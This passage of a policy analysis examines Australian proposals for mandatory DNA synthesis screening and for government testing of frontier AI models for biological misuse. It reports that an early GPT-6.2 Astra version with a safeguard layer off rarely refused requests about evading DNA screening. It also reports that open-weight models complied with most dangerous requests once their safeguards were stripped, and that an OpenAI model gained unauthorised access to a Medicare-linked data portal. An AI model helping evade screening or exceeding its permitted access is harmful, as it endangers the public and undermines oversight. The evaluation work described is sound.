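IFP now argues that more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers by 2030. This target counts companies, whereas the figure for current screening probably measures their share of the market, so the industry may be further from the target than it appears. A few large firms can make most of the world's DNA while many small ones screen nothing. There are roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, and someone trying to avoid a check cares how many of them screen rather than how much they sell.

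IFP's field guide also gives reasons to doubt that voluntary screening works well enough. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other researchers disputed its methods, but the guide says that several unpublished studies support the general finding. Its authors also had a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome sent to a shared office without anyone asking questions. There are good reasons to keep the details of the unpublished studies private, but this means outsiders cannot assess whether the studies are sound.

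A supplier pays for its own screening, but everyone benefits if it prevents an attack. Companies that screen can therefore lose business to cheaper rivals that don't. This helps explain why leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing the US open letter of June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial interest in a screening requirement, but that doesn't make them wrong about the gap.

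IFP acknowledges that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The case for compulsory screening is about a future risk, so it depends partly on how much AI helps attackers.

### How much coverage is needed

The 80% target comes partly from a model of a person trying to buy dangerous DNA. It includes the probabilities that fear of detection stops the person before they order, that they find a supplier that does not screen, that screening catches the order, that the supplier reports it to police, and that the person tries again. Low coverage makes little difference, because avoiding the few suppliers that screen is easy. The benefits increase quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

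If 80% of suppliers screen and they catch 90% of dangerous orders, screening would stop 72% of such orders placed with suppliers at random (0.8 × 0.9). With 20% coverage, it would stop only 18%. Even with 80% coverage, more than a quarter of dangerous orders would get through, so the model also relies on deterrence and reports to police.

The paper describes 80% as a target rather than a threshold. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wrote it, and its model relies on assumptions about attackers for which there is little data. The general conclusion that patchy screening does little is more reliable than the percentage.

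Deterrence also requires that attackers not know which suppliers screen, so IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. But under the Australian proposal, honest importers need to know which suppliers meet the permit condition. DAFF could keep its full list private and assess the supplier named in each application, but this would add to its work, and the signatories want the department to be transparent about the scheme.

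### What it would cost

The signatories say that their measures are low cost and that screening would place no additional burden on Australian researchers, businesses or the regulator. They cite an analysis of the UK by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. IFP reports that the analysis found mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, with a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. If both figures describe the same scenario, they imply that screening, though it may be an excellent investment, would cost about £60 million a year.

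Most of the benefit comes from averting harm from pandemics, so the result depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how often screening would stop it. The analysis also describes a British national mandate. An Australian permit condition would probably cost less, but it would also do less unless it changed what overseas suppliers did.

Some of the experts behind the cost evidence also signed the letter. Cassidy Nelson, its first signatory, directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Another signatory, Scott Weathers, co-wrote *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026), which predicts broadly similar results in the US. Sentinel Bio commissioned a comparable study of the EU, RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which, according to IFP, also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs.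 The British government heard the Centre's findings in January 2026. In an answer published the next month in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the minister Lord Vallance said only that his department was still monitoring the voluntary guidance.

Suppliers can check sequences cheaply with free software, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene-length order costs $70–$210, so the human check would add 7–20% to the price of a single order and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. The letter's condition would avoid this expense for most orders.

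DAFF's larger costs would come from the rest of the package, because someone has to verify that overseas suppliers comply and officers have to carry out more background checks. The signatories did not estimate either cost.

### Checking suppliers from Australia

A permit condition needs good evidence that a supplier screens properly. The 2024 US framework let suppliers vouch for their own screening, and later tests found that some of them screened poorly, according to IFP. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* also warns that screening software that looks for known threats becomes less reliable as AI helps people design unfamiliar sequences. Regular testing would therefore have to cover the software as well as the company's procedures.

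Australia would struggle to test suppliers around the world by itself. Since November it has had the easier option of accepting suppliers that qualify under the new US policy. NIST is due to test both suppliers and their software, so DAFF could rely on that work, although the results would then depend on NIST getting its funding.

Australia probably could not change the industry alone. China has about 33% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, the US 25% and the EU 11%. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no legal duty to screen. A supplier with few Australian customers could stop serving permit holders rather than pay for screening.

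Buyers can still influence suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects US market rules to spread screening in this way, through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. But the US is a far larger market than Australia. In November 2025, the charity hoped that Australia would lead and other nations would follow, but this now looks less realistic because the US has moved first. An Australian condition would have more influence if it matched the US standard, because a supplier could then sell to both markets after passing one set of checks.

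## The proposal to test AI models for biological misuse

DNA screening does not address the AI models themselves. Good Ancestors also wants the government to find out what the most capable models can do and to have some power over the companies that make them. Most of its testing proposals address AI risks in general, and biology is only one reason for them.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. For biology, testers rely mainly on knowledge tests, expert probing, and trials that compare how people perform with and without the model.

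A knowledge test is a fixed set of questions with known answers. It is cheap to run, and testers can give it to every new model and compare the results with those of older models and human experts. A high score shows that the model has information an attacker might want, but not that a beginner could use it.

In expert probing, often called red-teaming, biologists question a model at length, follow up on its answers and try to get past its refusals. They can find problems that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. But the results depend on who does the probing and how long they have, and finding no problems is only weak evidence that the model has none.

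Trials come closest to measuring uplift, but they are slow and expensive, and they use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones for safety. By the time researchers publish their results, developers have usually released stronger models.

Developers now also test how much biology a model can do by itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several such tests. In one, the model predicted whether experiments would support particular hypotheses. OpenAI used 21 results that academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have memorised them. In another, the model worked through a simulated laboratory task with harmless organisms. A simulation can reveal poor planning but does not test manual skill.

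Testers also need to separate what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. Tests with the safeguards off show what someone could do with a stolen model or one whose protections they had removed, while tests with them on show what an ordinary customer could get. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's latest flagship model and described them in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found no distinct jump in biological capability over earlier models. However, an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

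### What Good Ancestors asked for

In its 2024 submission to the Senate inquiry on adopting AI, Good Ancestors Policy proposed an institute that would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on the safety of frontier models and work with similar bodies abroad. Sadler gave evidence to the inquiry on 16 August. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), the independent senator quotes Sadler asking for "an Australian AI safety institute on the UK model". Sadler said the National AI Centre focused on getting people to use AI, a goal that he said competed with safety.

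A year later, in its cyber security submission, Good Ancestors pointed out that no regulation required anyone to assess models for dangerous information, or prohibited the release of models that posed such risks. It again asked for an institute, which it wanted to be "a technical, not regulatory, body". Binding rules would come from a separate AI Act with three main parts:

- Developers would have to publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company manages serious risks, and a scorecard for each model covering its capabilities, limitations and test results.
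- A regulator or minister could require companies to follow internationally recognised standards.
- Open-weight models would have to meet a higher standard for how well their safeguards resist removal.

None of these would directly ban the release of a model that failed a test, although the charity had just identified the lack of such a ban as a gap. Elsewhere in the submission, it suggested mandatory safety testing during development and "temporary deployment restrictions" if AI reached set capability benchmarks. A regulator might also adopt a standard that prevented release.

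The submission only implies biological testing. Good Ancestors included biological weapons among the threats and complained about the lack of regulation in the same passage. But when it listed what developers should disclose, it named offensive hacking, deception and autonomous operation. That is understandable in a submission about cyber security, but a government could adopt the recommendations as written without requiring any biological testing.

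Good Ancestors raised testing again on 30 April 2026 in *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers*. The government was proposing to let a minister restrict high-risk suppliers to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The charity argued that the minister could not judge an AI supplier without knowing its models' capabilities and test results. It also asked for a system for reporting AI incidents, which could be voluntary at first.

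It did not mention biology there, and the power would be poorly suited to this threat, because keeping a chatbot out of the electricity grid would not stop someone from asking it about viruses. The charity's argument about testing methods is more useful for biology. It wrote that the national institute's tests would work better if developers first stated what their models could do and what risks they carried. For instance, a company might state that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, and the institute could then check. The law would need to specify which claims companies must make, or a company could avoid scrutiny by claiming very little.

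### What the Senate and the government did

The Senate committee took frontier risks seriously but said little about biology. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's report, warned that frontier models might pose severe threats to public safety, and gave the design of chemical weapons as its example. It cited Good Ancestors Policy on the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which Australia and 27 other signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The charity had told the committee that signing committed Australia to developing ways to evaluate these models. The committee noted that some witnesses wanted an AI safety institute, and Pocock, in his additional comments, recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget.

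The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2025. Sadler welcomed it as a spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*. Good Ancestors was one of several groups that had called for an institute, along with the Business Council of Australia and the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering.

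In its formal reply to the Senate committee, dated March 2026, the government grouped the committee's recommendations by theme rather than accepting or rejecting each one (Australian Government, 2026). It said that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. It also said that the AISI would test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but "will not be a regulator". The reply's only reference to biology was to the group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI that Home Affairs coordinates.

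The AISI received $29.8 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, for its work on all AI risks. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it has begun safety testing of frontier systems. It has also set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, and completed a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of many AI systems acting together. The institute does not appear to have published its staff numbers or any results of biological tests, but it could have run such tests and shared sensitive results privately with other agencies.

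The government then moved towards binding rules. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly report incidents, or face significant penalties. Lexie White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would also have to assess risks and make continuing disclosures about their safety frameworks.

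The reported duties are much closer to the charity's proposed AI Act than the government's position in March was. But they do not single out biology, and the government was responding to a cyber incident, in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

| What the charity asked for | Link to biology in the charity's documents | Government position, early December 2026 |
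|---|---|---|
| An institute that evaluates advanced models | Implied by its concern about misuse | AISI set up; it tests and advises |
| Published safety frameworks and model scorecards | Implied; the listed disclosures concern cyber risks | Disclosures about safety frameworks announced |
| Power to require recognised standards | None specific | Safety and security standards and a regulator announced |
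| Stronger safeguards for open-weight models | None specific | No specific rule announced |
| Reporting of AI incidents | None | Mandatory reporting announced |

The new duties could cover biology if the standards require it. The government would have to decide which dangers to test for, who does the testing, and what a company must do after a bad result, because a duty to allow a test does not by itself require the company to pass it.

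### Existing regulators or a new law

Until November, the government preferred to leave AI risks to existing regulators. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that the AISI would give these regulators independent advice to help ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. This approach has advantages, because existing regulators know their fields and companies avoid a second set of rules for the same conduct. Several industry groups similarly argued to the Senate committee that the government should clarify and strengthen existing laws before writing new ones.

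Good Ancestors replied that a patchwork of regulators causes confusion and leaves gaps around general-purpose models. It wanted a law that dealt with these risks "at their source", meaning the developer. The argument is strong for biology, because neither DAFF nor the Gene Technology Regulator is responsible for what a chatbot tells people. Their powers apply only once someone tries to import or make something.

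The government's own industry department had partly conceded the point when it told the committee that the regulatory framework did not sufficiently address known AI risks, as the Parliament of Australia chapter records. The government later dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, according to Henry Fraser of Queensland University of Technology's law school.

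The charity and the government agreed that the AISI itself should only advise. This makes sense because companies may share more with researchers who cannot fine them. The charity and the government disagreed about whether another body should have binding powers, and the November announcement largely settled that in the charity's favour.

The government also created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to draft national AI standards, and legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that the office would have no statutory powers, and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said it would create "more bureaucracy", SBS reported. In the prime minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, ministers presented the standards mainly as a way to secure AI investment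 on Australia's terms, so they may do little about biological misuse.

### Who should do the testing

Australia could rely on foreign institutes instead. The UK AI Security Institute has a chemical and biological risks team that shares its findings with AI companies and allied governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). A model would give much the same help to someone making a weapon in Sydney as in London. Australia's AISI would waste part of its small budget by repeating British tests.

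Good Ancestors argued in 2025 that relying on foreign institutes and AI companies' own laboratories limited Australia's ability to assess risks for itself. This argument gained support in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

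If the US government can delay Britain's access to AI models, it can delay Australia's too. An Australian institute "on the UK model" would also depend on companies agreeing to share their models, as the UK institute has. A legal duty to allow evaluation would help, because a company would risk penalties if it sold a model in Australia without complying. But the company might instead release the model later in Australia, or not at all.

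The AISI could still do useful work with little early access to models. It could check foreign results, test models after release, and study questions that matter more to Australia, such as livestock diseases. For this work, it needs a few people who understand both biology and AI more than it needs a copy of the British programme.

There is a similar dispute over whether developers can test their own models. Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, but they also want to release them. In its April submission, Good Ancestors called voluntary disclosure unreliable because testing methods are not standardised and companies often do not publish results.

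SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence for outside testing, since OpenAI changed the model after an independent group found a weakness. It is also a modest example. Versions with full production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so ordinary customers would probably have been protected anyway. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, enough time for knowledge tests and expert probing but not for a long laboratory trial. It could test a version without safeguards only because OpenAI provided one.

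### Models that anyone can download

Testing is least useful for open-weight models that have already been released. A company can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but once it publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies and remove the safeguards. Good Ancestors cited research in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as released, but about 95% after researchers removed the safeguards. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers, which may still be poor, but the researchers also found that larger models posed greater misuse risks.

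Testers therefore need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and examine it before its release, and someone needs the power to act on the results. An Australian regulator would have limited reach, because a developer with no business in Australia could publish a model abroad and Australians could download it. Testing the model after release could still help the government judge how urgently it needs other defences, but the government could not withdraw the model.

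Good Ancestors accepted that open-weight models have significant benefits, including for people defending computer systems, and did not ask for a ban on them. It wanted the law to let the government adjust the balance between benefits and risks as the risks changed. It acknowledged that its proposal for stronger safeguards faces a technical problem because current methods suppress dangerous information without removing it. A developer could instead try to keep the information out of the model, but would have to do so during training, before a test of the finished model could reveal the danger.

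Keeping a model private may also not fully prevent misuse. Some developers of specialised biological tools publish only part of their methods, partly to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute and SecureBio have built a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate such tools from limited information. If they can, withholding a tool will provide less protection than its developer expects.

### Why the charity wants both testing and screening

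Each measure could help where the other fails. Screening may stop someone who planned an attack with an open-weight model. Someone who buys from a supplier that does not screen may still need expert help to use what they receive.

As an illustration, if model safeguards stopped half of all attempts and screening stopped half of the rest, together they would stop three-quarters. They would stop fewer if the people who got past the safeguards were also good at getting past screening, which is likely for a skilled group.

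AI could also weaken both barriers at once by teaching someone biology and helping them avoid screening, so SecureBio's test of whether a model refuses to give such help is relevant to both of the charity's proposals. If the AISI ran similar tests, it could warn DAFF when a new model made screening less reliable. DAFF could then tighten the checks it expected of suppliers, provided it already had a screening condition.
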